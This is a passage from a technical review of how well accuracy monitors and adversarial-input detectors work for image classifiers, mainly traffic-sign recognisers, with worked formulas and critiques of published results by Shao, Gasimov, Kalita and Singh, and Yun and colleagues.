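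Suppose three right answers each have confidence 0.9 with a lower bound of 0.7, and one wrong answer has confidence 0.6 with an upper bound of 0.8. The score is 0.0975 without an attack and at most $(3\times0.3^2+0.8^2)/4=0.2275$ with one.

Their second measure, the certified calibration error, is the largest calibration error that an attack within the radius can cause on a labelled set. It helps estimate accuracy because mean confidence never differs from accuracy by more than the calibration error. If the certified error is 12 points, mean confidence is within 12 points of true accuracy on that set under any attack within the radius. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so Emde and colleagues find it numerically and describe the result as an approximate certificate. The true worst case may therefore be somewhat higher.

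## The 2020 experiment that trained an accuracy monitor and tested it on attacked signs

An attacker who can imitate normal softmax outputs can defeat any accuracy estimate based on those outputs alone, but labels from the attacked batch can provide the missing information. Shao and colleagues built a monitor from small neural networks that take the classifier's softmax output and predict whether its answer is right. The user retrains these networks with labels for 1% of the new batch. In their hardest traffic-sign test, the half-altered set of 30,000 signs, the monitor estimated accuracy at 41.62%, and the true accuracy was 42.91%.

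### How the monitor works

The monitor needs no access to the classifier's weights, inner layers or training data. Someone who has bought a classifier as a sealed product can therefore use it, provided they have some labelled images of a similar kind to start from. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a labelled reference set, and record each softmax output and whether the answer was right. Train 20 small networks to predict the second from the first. The networks start from different random weights, and training uses dropout, which switches off random units so that a network does not come to rely on a few of them.
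2. Run the classifier on the new batch and pass its softmax outputs to the 20 networks. Each network returns a probability $s$ that the answer is right. Label the 1% of images on which the networks are least certain on average.
3. Retrain the last part of each network on the new labels, and leave the earlier layers as they were.
4. Count an answer as right if $s$ is at least 0.5. The share of right answers is one network's accuracy estimate, and the mean over the 20 networks is the final one.

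For a batch of $n$ images, where $s_b(p_i)$ is the probability from network $b$ for the softmax output $p_i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_b(p_i)\ge 0.5].$$

The measure of uncertainty in step 2 is the entropy of the right-or-wrong prediction,

$$H(s)=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $s$ is 0.5, 0.47 when $s$ is 0.9 and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.99. The labels therefore go to images for which the monitor's probability is close to 0.5, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

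For traffic signs, each network takes 43 numbers as input and has two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units. Shao and colleagues kept both hidden layers fixed and retrained only the output layer. It has about 50 weights per output, which is few enough to learn from 300 labels.

### Estimates for signs and photographs

The sign classifier was a convolutional network trained on about 27,000 images. The experiment almost certainly tests only classification, although Shao and colleagues call the task traffic sign detection and cite a German detection benchmark. They describe 40,000 samples in 43 classes and resized other images to 30 × 30 pixels to match, which indicates that the samples were already cropped to the signs.

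They estimated accuracy on four sets:

- The clean set has 10,000 test signs.
- The shifted set has 10,000 test signs, rotated by up to 10 degrees and moved by up to a tenth of the image. It was also the reference set for pre-training the monitor.
- The mixed set has 18,000 signs from the shifted set and 12,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles. Every answer to one of these photographs counts as wrong.
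- The attacked set has 15,000 signs from the shifted set and 15,000 signs altered with DeepFool.

The table compares the monitor with four simpler estimates. Thresholded confidence counts an answer as right if its confidence is above a cut-off fitted on the reference set, and thresholded entropy does the same with the entropy of the softmax output. Temperature scaling rescales the confidences using the labels from step 2 and then averages them. All figures are percentages.

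| | Clean | Shifted | Mixed | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 97.34 | 84.01 | 51.47 | 42.91 |
| Accuracy monitor | 97.35 | 84.14 | 53.62 | 41.62 |
| Thresholded confidence | 98.37 | 79.91 | 56.90 | 48.86 |
| Thresholded entropy | 96.21 | 78.66 | 58.21 | 48.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 98.55 | 80.04 | 71.57 | 68.84 |
| Average confidence | 98.95 | 93.90 | 88.61 | 91.76 |

The monitor's estimates were the closest to the true accuracy on every set. On the attacked set, its estimate was 1.3 points too low, while the estimates from the two thresholds were 5 to 6 points too high and the one from temperature scaling was 26 points too high. The result on the shifted set is weak evidence, because the monitor was trained on those images and their labels.

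A second experiment used ordinary photographs in ten classes and VGG16, a common network. On 10,000 images that included DeepFool images, true accuracy was 37.80% and the monitor's estimate was 38.66%. The estimates from other methods were 50.35% for thresholded confidence, 53.80% for thresholded entropy, 78.81% for average confidence and 86.18% for temperature scaling.

These comparisons favour the monitor because it had labels from the attacked batch, whereas the two thresholds came entirely from the reference set. Some of its advantage may come from the labels rather than the method. Testing the monitor without step 3 would help check this. Shao and colleagues write that pre-training alone may not be good enough, but their tables include no figures for a monitor without the new labels.

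### What the attacked set implies

The figure of 42.91% is an average over two very different halves. If the classifier reads 84.01% of the ordinary half correctly, as it does in the shifted set, its accuracy on the altered half is

$$2\times 42.91\%-84.01\%=1.81\%.$$

The mixed set provides a check, because all its right answers must come from the 60% of images that show signs. Accuracy on those signs is therefore 51.47%/0.6, or 85.8%. If accuracy is the same on the ordinary half of the attacked set, it is almost exactly zero on the altered half. Either way, DeepFool fooled the classifier on nearly all the altered images.

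To estimate accuracy on this set, a monitor therefore needs to do little more than reject the DeepFool images and know that the classifier is right on about 84% of the others. The second part was easy, because the others came from the set used for pre-training. A monitor that rejected every altered sign and passed 84.14% of the rest, as it did on the shifted set, would give an estimate of 42.07%. The actual estimate was slightly lower still. (The stated sizes do not quite fit together, since Shao and colleagues took 15,000 and 18,000 signs from a set of 10,000. They may have drawn some signs more than once or made further rotated copies.)

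The same arithmetic shows where the threshold estimates were wrong. Thresholded confidence passed 79.91% of the shifted set. If it passed the same share of the ordinary half, it must have passed about 18% of the altered half to reach 48.86% overall. The figure for thresholded entropy is about 17%. Most altered signs therefore fell below the confidence cut-off, even though their mean confidence works out at 89.6%, not far below the 93.9% for ordinary signs.

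### How much the labels would have shown by themselves

Accuracy measured on a random sample of 300 signs from this set has a standard error of 2.9 points, so about one in three such samples would give an estimate within 1.3 points of the true accuracy. Counting the correct classifications in one sample could therefore easily have produced an estimate as close as the monitor's.

Shao and colleagues conclude that random sampling needs at least 10% of the labels to match the monitor. They base this on the highest and lowest of 100 random estimates, but they report only one monitor estimate for each set. A fairer comparison is between the monitor's error and the average error of a random sample, which is about 0.8 standard errors. A random sample of roughly 900 signs, or 3%, has an average error of 1.3 points. By this measure, the monitor with 300 labels estimated accuracy about as well as random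 sampling with 900, although a single result is weak evidence for any such ratio.

There is also a stronger baseline than random sampling. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses the classifier's last hidden layer to choose a representative sample, and it reports the same precision as random sampling with about half the labels. With 300 labels, this would reduce the standard error on the attacked signs to about 2 points. Shao and colleagues cite the method but do not include it in their comparison. It needs access to the classifier's internal layers, whereas their monitor does not.

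The monitor looks better across all the experiments. The table compares, in percentage points, its error on each set of signs or ten-class photographs with the standard error of a random sample with the same number of labels.

| Set | Labels | Monitor's error | Standard error of random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 100 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Shifted signs | 100 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| Mixed signs | 300 | 2.15 | 2.9 |
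| Attacked signs | 300 | 1.29 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 900 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| STL-10 | 80 | 0.39 | 5.4 |
| Attacked ten-class photographs | 100 | 0.86 | 4.8 |

CINIC-10 and STL-10 have the same kind of classes as CIFAR-10 but different images. Four more estimates, for two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, were off by 0.05 to 0.74 points, with standard errors between 3.3 and 4.7.

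All twelve of the monitor's errors are smaller than one standard error. If the twelve results are independent, random samples would do this well about 1% of the time. So the pre-training probably helps, at least when the new images resemble the reference set. The monitor's advantage was smallest on the mixed signs, CINIC-10 and the attacked signs, where its errors were between 0.45 and 0.75 standard errors.

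One of the published figures for random sampling must be wrong. The reported accuracy estimates from 1% samples of CINIC-10 range from 65.00% to 73.40%, which would put all 100 estimates below the true accuracy of 76.17%. The 73.40% figure is also the lower end of the range for 10% samples, so it is probably a copying error.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the monitor could follow changes over time. They drew 100 random batches of 500 images from STL-10, none containing an attack, and found that the monitor tracked each batch's accuracy more closely than estimates made by labelling 100 random images per batch. However, the batches' accuracies varied little, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Guessing 63% for every batch would also have beaten random labelling, which had a standard error of more than 4 points.

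### A margin of error that is too small

Shao and colleagues report the standard deviation of the 20 estimates as a measure of uncertainty. For the attacked signs it was 0.1 percentage points, but the error was 13 times as large. An operator who took two standard deviations as the margin of error would report an accuracy between 41.4% and 41.8%, and the true figure is outside that range. On the mixed signs the standard deviation was 0.5 points and the error was about four times as large.

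The 20 networks take the same softmax outputs and learn from the same new labels, so they can all make the same mistake. Their spread measures only how much they disagree. The spread was between 1.2 and 3.7 points for the ten-class photographs, larger than the error in every case. It was too small on the two hardest sign sets and rather wide elsewhere, and an operator without the correct labels could not tell whether it was too small or too wide.

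### A better average from the same ranking

The AUPR, which depends on how a monitor ranks the answers and not on its cut-off, is less favourable. Shao and colleagues don't state whether right or wrong answers are the positives, but the results on clean signs imply that they must be the wrong ones. Accuracy on those signs is 97.34%, so even the worst possible ranking would have an AUPR of about 0.90 if right answers were the positives. The published values are between 0.61 and 0.66.

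On the attacked signs, 57.09% of the answers are wrong, so the chance level for AUPR is 0.571. The monitor scored 0.8414, the same as plain confidence (the largest number in the softmax output), and the entropy of the softmax output scored slightly higher at 0.8471. All three were well above chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. The monitor did better than plain confidence on the sets without an attack, with 0.659 against 0.611 on the clean signs and 0.909 against 0.887 on the mixed ones.

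(Some caution is in order about the exact tie. The monitor's AUPR also equals that of entropy to four decimal places on both CINIC-10 and STL-10. Three such ties between different scores would be a remarkable coincidence, and there may be further copying errors.)

If the published values are right, the monitor improves on plain confidence only in estimating average accuracy on the attacked signs. Plain confidence gives an estimate 6 points too high because its cut-off came from signs without an attack, while retraining on labels from the attacked batch gives the monitor a better cut-off. This would help a fleet operator who wants to know how many signs the cars misread, but it would not help a car decide whether to trust a particular reading, because the monitor and plain confidence rank the readings equally well.

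### Labels chosen by entropy

Labelling the most uncertain images is a standard technique in active learning, which aims to train a good model from few labels. But Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that the least certain cases tend to be harder than average, so measuring accuracy on them alone is likely to overstate the error rate of the whole set.

The monitor avoids the simplest form of this bias because it uses the 300 labelled images as training data instead of counting the right answers among them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that such bias in training sometimes helps a model to generalise. But the labels still affect the estimate indirectly, because they come from images where the monitor's probability is close to 0.5, and the retrained output layer applies what it learned from them to the other 29,700 signs.

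Temperature scaling is more vulnerable to this problem because Shao and colleagues fitted its one constant to the same unrepresentative labels. It estimated accuracy at 40.66% on CINIC-10, 36 points too low, and at 88.03% on STL-10, 25 points too high. Fitting it to randomly chosen labels would have made the comparison fairer.

The more serious problem for adversarial inputs is that entropy-based selection never chooses an image for labelling if the monitor is confidently wrong about it. Suppose an attacker alters 3,000 of 30,000 signs so that the classifier misreads all of them and the monitor gives each answer a probability of 0.99. If at least 300 of the remaining signs have probabilities closer to 0.5, those signs get all 300 labels. The monitor then gets no labels for the altered signs and counts all 3,000 as correctly read. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 altered signs,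 and the estimated accuracy would drop by several points.

DeepFool probably does not cause this problem, because it stops so close to the boundary that the monitor's output for many of its images may well be uncertain, and those images would then be chosen for labelling. Shao and colleagues do not report how many of the 300 labelled signs were altered or misread, which would have shown whether choosing signs by entropy helped.

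### One attack, aimed only at the classifier

Both attacked sets in this experiment came from DeepFool, and results for DeepFool do not carry over to other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average confidence on misread DeepFool images was only 54.0%, and confidence alone separated them from correctly read images with an AUROC of 0.950. For the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, the AUROC was 0.144. This is far below 0.5, which means that the misread images usually had higher confidence than the correctly read ones, and a confidence threshold would have rejected the correct answers first.

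Networks' confidence on DeepFool images also varies. The average of 54.0% is far below the 89.6% calculated from the averages for the altered signs, perhaps because the networks or the attack settings differed. In both cases, though, confidence was lower on DeepFool images than on ordinary ones, and a monitor can use that difference.

A year before the accuracy monitor, Aigrain and Detyniecki also trained a small network to predict whether a classifier was right. Their network reads the classifier's raw scores instead of the softmax output, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give the same softmax output as 3, −1 and −1, so a monitor that reads only that output cannot distinguish them. On a classifier for handwritten digits, the largest raw score averaged 16.5 for correctly read images. For misread images, it averaged 10.8 under the BIM attack, 8.8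 under FGSM and 3.4 under DeepFool.

With the raw scores as input, the AUROC for BIM images of CIFAR-10 rose from 0.144 to 0.979, but for DeepFool it fell from 0.950 to 0.890. The network was trained with 700 images from each of these attacks and might have done much worse without them. The accuracy monitor's 300 labelled images include such examples only if selection by entropy happens to pick them.

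None of these attacks takes the monitor into account. An attacker who knows the monitor could look for an image that the classifier misreads but that the monitor rates as very likely to be classified correctly. The monitor is an ordinary neural network on top of the classifier, so the usual white-box methods work on it as well. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, had already shown that existing attack methods can exploit properties of the softmax function, so its output is a poor guide to the strength of an adversarial image. Shao and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so their estimates of 41.62% and 38.66% don't show how the monitor would perform against one.

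### Successors

No other group seems to have published a replication of the sign experiment. The closest thing to one is a companion paper, *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, in which Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) again mixed equal numbers of ordinary and DeepFool images but used photographs instead of signs and chose some of the labels at random.

Their method reads the raw scores and adds an extra class for misclassified images. If $\mu_{\hat y}$ is the new probability of the classifier's answer and $\mu_{K+1}$ is the probability of the extra class, one version of the corrected confidence is

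$$1-\sqrt{(1-\mu_{\hat y})\,\mu_{K+1}}.$$

For example, it is 0.65 when $\mu_{\hat y}=0.6$ and $\mu_{K+1}=0.3$. Shao and colleagues pre-trained this calibrator on rotated and shifted photographs, then adapted it to the attacked set with 320 randomly chosen labels and used another 200 to tune its settings. The table shows the results on three attacked sets, with VGG16 and ResNet-50 as the classifiers. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

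| | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, original confidence | 48.9% | 27.8% | 37.2% |
| Calibration error, temperature scaling with 30,000 labels | 34.1% | 6.4% | 15.5% |
| Calibration error, extra class with 520 labels | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| AUROC, original confidence | 0.923 | 0.730 | 0.916 |
| AUROC, extra class with 520 labels | 0.872 | 0.732 | 0.858 |

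The calibration error fell sharply in all three cases, but the ranking became worse in two and barely changed in the third. This agrees with the result for signs, where labels from the attacked batch improved the average but not the ranking. Unrepresentative labels were not the only reason temperature scaling failed, since its error on the first set in the table was 34.1% even with 30,000 randomly chosen labels.

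A calibration error of 3.8% guarantees that mean confidence is within 3.8 points of accuracy on the images tested. Counting the right answers on 520 randomly chosen labelled images estimates accuracy with a standard error of 2.2 points, so Shao and colleagues have not shown that their calibrator estimates a batch's accuracy better than counting does. Its benefit is a more realistic confidence for each image, which a count cannot provide.

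Other researchers tried to estimate accuracy without new labels. *Aries* (2022) runs the classifier on an image several times with different units switched off and uses the variation in its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. It sorts a labelled test set into buckets by uncertainty and records the accuracy in each one. It then sorts the new images into the same buckets and assumes that the recorded accuracies still hold. If accuracy was 99% in a low-uncertainty bucket and 60% in a high-uncertainty one, and 70% of the new images fall into the first and the rest into the second, the estimate is $0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.60=87.3\%$. An altered sign that the classifier misreads with little variation goes into the low-uncertainty bucket and counts as 99% likely to be right. The accuracy monitor has the same weakness before retraining.

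Kossen and colleagues also used a helper model that learns from each new label, but they replaced selection by entropy with random selection at known, unequal probabilities. This let them remove the bias by weighting the results.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reviews a wider group of monitors that rely on softmax confidence. It reports that they need little computation and are promising for detecting unfamiliar images and attacks, but appear to perform worse at finding the classifier's actual errors.

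## Experiments with monitors that check one image at a time

Shao and colleagues needed labels from the attacked batch because their monitor used only the softmax output, which an attacker can manipulate. A monitor that also uses information the attacker did not try to control may not need such labels. Since the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have proposed monitors that estimate how probable the pixels are, look for inconsistencies between layers, or check whether the output stays stable when the image changes slightly. None of them needs attacked images or labels from the road.

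Most published figures for these monitors measure how well they separate attacked images from clean ones, but accuracy depends on whether their alarms cancel wrong answers, which these figures leave out.

### How probable the pixels are

Gasimov built an adversarial detector from a normalising flow, a neural network that learns how probable different images are. The flow $g$ converts an image $x$ into a set of numbers $z=g(x)$. Training adjusts $g$ until the numbers for clean images look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, whose density is $p_Z$. The density of the image is then

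$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(g(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how typical the numbers are, and the second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around the image. The monitor's score is $-\log p(x)$, so improbable images score high.

For example, suppose the brightness $x$ of a single pixel averages 0.5 in clean signs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow is then $z=(x-0.5)/0.1$. It stretches all brightness values equally, so the score rises by $z^2/2$ as $x$ moves away from 0.5. A brightness of 0.6 adds 0.5 to the score, and a brightness of 0.8 adds 4.5.

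The thousands of values in a real image depend on one another, since neighbouring pixels on a red rim usually have nearly the same shade. Gasimov's flow captures such relations with a long chain of reversible steps. The most important step splits the values into two halves, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and uses a small network to calculate a scale $s$ and a shift $t$ from it, which then change the other half to

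$$b'=s(a)\,b+t(a).$$

Given $a$ and $b'$, one can recalculate $s$ and $t$ and recover $b$, so the step loses no information. It stretches volume by the product of the scales. Further steps mix the halves. Because the flow learns how pixels vary together in clean images, fine adversarial noise can make an image improbable even if every pixel has an ordinary brightness.

Gasimov tested the flow with six classifiers on each of four collections of signs. The collections were GTSRB, LISA, DFG (detailed photographs of 200 kinds of sign in Slovenia) and Synset (computer-generated signs). The attacks were FGSM, PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD was the strongest. The table gives the range of accuracies over the six classifiers and the mean AUROC for separating attacked signs from clean ones. Mahalanobis distance, an older method, measures how far a sign's inner features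 lie from the averages for the classes, allowing for the features' usual spread.

| | GTSRB | LISA | DFG | Synset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean signs | 96.1–99.4% | 99.3–99.9% | 88.1–96.1% | 90.7–98.3% |
| Accuracy under APGD | 2.1–7.4% | 0.4–21.1% | 0.1–2.7% | at most 0.03% |
| AUROC, confidence | 0.636 | 0.571 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.964 |
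| AUROC, flow on the image | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.851 | 0.973 |
| AUROC, flow on image and first-layer features | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.967 |

The flow did far better than confidence, which was at chance on two of the collections. It had a smaller lead over Mahalanobis distance, and almost no lead on DFG. Against APGD, the flow exceeded 0.98 for only 6 of the 24 combinations of classifier and collection, and for none on DFG, although Gasimov writes that it routinely does so. The weak results on DFG matter because its detailed photographs are closer to what a modern car camera records than the small crops of GTSRB.

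Gasimov's large budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, also makes attacks easier for the flow to detect. Suppose an attack in the one-pixel example is equally likely to raise or lower the brightness by the full budget. If the budget is measured in standard deviations, the average score then rises by half the budget's square. The rise is 0.5 for a budget of 0.1 but only 0.05 for the standard 8/255. A real flow is more complicated, but if its signal also grows with the square of the budget, the signal would be about ten times weaker at 8/255. The AUROCs in the table may therefore be much higher than the flow would achieve on ordinary attacks.

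It is also hard to tell from these results how the flow would perform in a car. Gasimov sensibly proposes setting the alarm threshold from the scores of clean validation signs, but tabulates only AUROCs, which don't show how many attacks the flow would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### Adding the classifier's features to the flow

A flow that examines only pixels has no information about how the classifier responds to them. Gasimov therefore built a second version, which enlarges the activity of one of the classifier's layers to the size of the image and models the two together. Gasimov expected an attack to make the inner features look unnatural.

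Detection became worse with features from deep layers. Gasimov attributes this to successful attacks making the deep features look natural for the wrong class. If the classifier labels an altered stop sign as a 30 speed limit, its last layers produce much the same pattern as for a real 30 sign, and the flow's training data included many such patterns.

This can only be part of the explanation. The flow is supposed to learn which features go with which images, so it should assign a very low probability to a picture of a stop sign paired with the features of a 30 speed-limit sign. It must have failed to learn this well. Gasimov's other explanation, that hundreds of extra channels leave the training data too sparse, would account for that.

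Combining the image with features from the first layer gave a better flow than the image alone in 39 of 72 comparisons, which doesn't support Gasimov's conclusion that adding features hurts everywhere. On GTSRB the flow on the image alone was better for all six classifiers under all three attacks. On LISA and DFG the combined flow was better for five of the six classifiers under every attack, and on Synset each version was better in half the comparisons. First-layer features respond to edges and textures, which adversarial noise disturbs before the classifier has done much to turn them into the pattern of another class.

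Speed is a better reason to leave out the first-layer features. On LISA, the flow added 0.3 milliseconds to each classification when it used the image alone, and 3 to 22 milliseconds, depending on the classifier, when it also used the features. This delay can add up when a camera frame contains several signs.

Gasimov didn't test physical attacks. A sticker changes only a small part of the sign, so the pixels as a whole may remain probable enough to pass. Gasimov suggests that the combined flow might do better on such attacks, since a small sticker that changes the classifier's answer must have a large effect on its deep features.

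### Whether the answer survives a small change

Another way to test an answer is to change the image slightly and classify it again. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six mild changes to each image: a rotation by 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, a little noise, a little blur and JPEG compression. They record the share $S$ of changes that leave the label as it was and the average change $D$ in confidence, and combine the two into a consistency score,

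$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D).$$

If one change in six flips the label and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is $0.5\times0.833+0.5\times0.94=0.887$.

It seems natural to trust an answer that survives all six changes, but the score may simply repeat what the classifier's ordinary output already shows. Kalita and Singh investigate this with an inequality. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the largest raw score and the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the raw scores after a change to the image. If the label flips, then

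$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the straight-line length of $\Delta$. The proof takes two steps:

1. For a rival class to overtake the winner, its score must gain at least $\gamma$ on the winner's score.
2. The difference between two of the changes is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the pair, and the changes in other classes can only make $\Delta$ longer.

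With raw scores of 5, 1 and 1, the margin is 4, so $\Delta$ must have length at least $4/\sqrt2=2.83$ to flip the prediction. The $\Delta$ that lowers the first score by 2 and raises the second by 2 has exactly this length and makes the two scores equal.

Whether an answer flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The ordinary output already includes the margin, so counting flips adds information only if the scores move differently for misread images than for correctly read images with the same margin. On clean images, the movement barely differs. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and, within each group, used how far the scores moved to try to separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to chance.

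The consistency score was worse than confidence at finding errors on clean images. Kalita and Singh froze the pre-trained weights of four convolutional networks and trained only a new last layer for each of four image datasets. Consistency had a mean AUROC of 0.819 and confidence 0.876, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The gap was smaller for 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, where consistency scored 0.904 and confidence 0.920. Checking consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long as a single classification.

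A classifier can also be consistently wrong. On retinal scans that had not been attacked, one network in the study had a mean consistency of 0.930 but an accuracy of 62.9%, so its mean consistency would overestimate its accuracy by 30 points. One cause was that some diseases were rarer in the training data than in the test data, and the networks seldom predicted them. Correcting for this reduced the average gap between accuracy and consistency on these scans by about 40%.

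Consistency did no better in ATC, a method designed to estimate accuracy by counting the images that score above a threshold. Kalita and Singh tested ATC on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. Its average error was 4.9 percentage points with confidence as the score and 12.4 points with consistency, which was worse than the 9.1 points for plain average confidence.

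The inequality can also guarantee, with a bounded probability of error, that an answer will stay the same under the six changes, without applying them to the new image. For each unlabelled calibration image, one calculates $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for the most disruptive change, then sets a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. A new image passes if its margin exceeds the threshold. The probability that an image passes and any of the changes alters its answer is then at most 5%. In 84 runs, an average of 23.2% of images passed, and the classifiers were right on 98.9% of them and 82.6% of the others.

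This makes a low-compute filter for clean images, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. It also requires new images to resemble the calibration images. An attack that produces a wrong answer with a large margin could get a misread sign past the filter.

### When an attack raises confidence

The ordinary output is less informative under attack, and consistency then adds information. Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured how well several scores separated clean from attacked images. The table includes feature drift, which is how much the activity in the last hidden layer changes under the same six changes to the image.

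| AUROC, clean against attacked | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The AUROCs for confidence are below 0.5 because PGD usually left the classifier more confident about an attacked image than about a clean one. This happened in 63% of pairs at 2/255 and in almost 98% at 8/255.

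One could reverse the rule and treat high confidence as suspicious. At 8/255 this would give an AUROC of 0.977, better than anything else in the table. But on ordinary images it would flag the answers most likely to be right, and it would fail against DeepFool, which left misread images with low confidence in Aigrain and Detyniecki's tests. Whether errors come with high or low confidence also varies between sets of signs. Under PGD, Gasimov found that confidence had an AUROC between 0.19 and 0.36 for five of the six classifiers on Synset, but above 0.5 for all six on GTSRB.

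Consistency works here because blur and similar changes partly remove the noise that the attack added. The label may then revert, which would not happen to a clean image with the same margin. The signal weakened as the budget grew. The inequality suggests that this is because a larger budget lets PGD give the wrong class a larger margin, so that mild changes no longer move the scores far enough to flip the label. Feature drift does not require a flip, and it was the best of these scores at every budget, excluding the reversed confidence rule.

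Kalita and Singh wrote down their prediction that consistency would beat confidence under attack before they ran the experiment. It did in all 42 runs, at every budget. They are therefore unlikely to have merely selected a favourable comparison. But the images were 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on traffic signs.

### Finding attacks is not the same as finding errors

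Detecting adversarial images is not enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy, because the classifier may still read some of them correctly. In Gasimov's tests on LISA, the ResNet18 classifier read 70.81% of the signs correctly after an FGSM attack, and the flow separated those attacked signs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.995. If an operator counted every flagged sign as misread, the estimated accuracy on the attacked signs would be close to zero, about 70 points too low. Under APGD, the same classifier read only 0.65% of the signs correctly, so the same assumption would cause little error. The alarms look much the same under both attacks, so estimating accuracy from them requires knowing how often the attack succeeds.

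Kalita and Singh report results for both tasks. The budgets and the networks tested differ between the rows below, so only results within the same row can be compared fairly.

| Task | Consistency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong, clean images only | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| Clean against attacked, 2/255 | 0.829 | 0.370 |
| Right against wrong, clean and attacked images together, 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
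| Right against wrong, attacked images only, 4/255 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The third row is less informative than it looks. If an attack fools the classifier on most images, the wrong answers in a mixed set are mainly on attacked images, so a score that separates attacked images from clean ones will also separate wrong answers from right ones. The last row avoids this problem, and consistency still did well. But that result comes from only four networks, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time, so few right answers remained to compare with the wrong ones.

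Confidence is slightly better than consistency at finding errors on clean images but much worse than chance under PGD, while consistency is tolerable on both. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine the two and tested it on photographs with random noise, which also inflates confidence. When they trained the model on labelled images with the same kind of noise, its AUROC was 0.13 higher than that of confidence features alone. When they trained it on clean images only, the gain was 0.009. When they left blurred images out of the training data and tested on them, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

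So the combination needs labelled examples of the same disturbance it will be used on. Shao and colleagues found much the same requirement for their accuracy monitor, which uses a quite different method.

### Inconsistency between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look inside the classifier. They start from the observation that the effect of an attack often grows abruptly at a few points on its way through the network. Let $d_k$ be the squared difference between the activity of layer $k$ for a clean image and for its altered version, divided by the number of values in the layer. The amplification from one layer to the next is essentially

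$$A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

Yun and colleagues estimated a normal upper limit for each amplification $A_k$ from harmless changes such as cropping and mirroring. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, at least one amplification exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked images, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total on average.

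These measurements require the clean original image, which a car does not have. The detector therefore uses two substitutes that work on a single image. Yun and colleagues fit both using only clean images.

The recovery test uses small networks that reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. They learn to do this for clean images, so their errors grow if an attack has broken the usual relation between the layers. With $m$ recovered layers and squared errors $e_1,\dots,e_m$, the score is

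$$\mathrm{RT}=\bigl(\log m-H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\bigr)\,\log\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_k e_k\Bigr).$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when the errors are equal, so the first factor is larger when the errors are concentrated in a few layers. The second factor measures their average size. Three errors of 3 give a score of 0 because the first factor is 0. Errors of 1, 1 and 7 have the same average but give a score of about 1.17.

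The logit test applies a few slight transformations to the image. Yun and colleagues train the transformations to disturb the inner layers of the network while leaving its output for clean images nearly unchanged. The test score is high if the output changes a lot relative to the inner layers. This resembles the consistency score, except that the transformations are learned and the change in output is compared with the change in the inner layers.

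The detector combines the two tests by finding each score's percentile among the scores of clean images, converting the percentile to a z-score, and adding the squares of the two z-scores. An image at the 97.5th percentile on one test and at the median on the other gets $1.96^2+0^2=3.84$, while clean images average about 2. Squaring removes the sign, so an unusually low score on either test also counts as suspicious.

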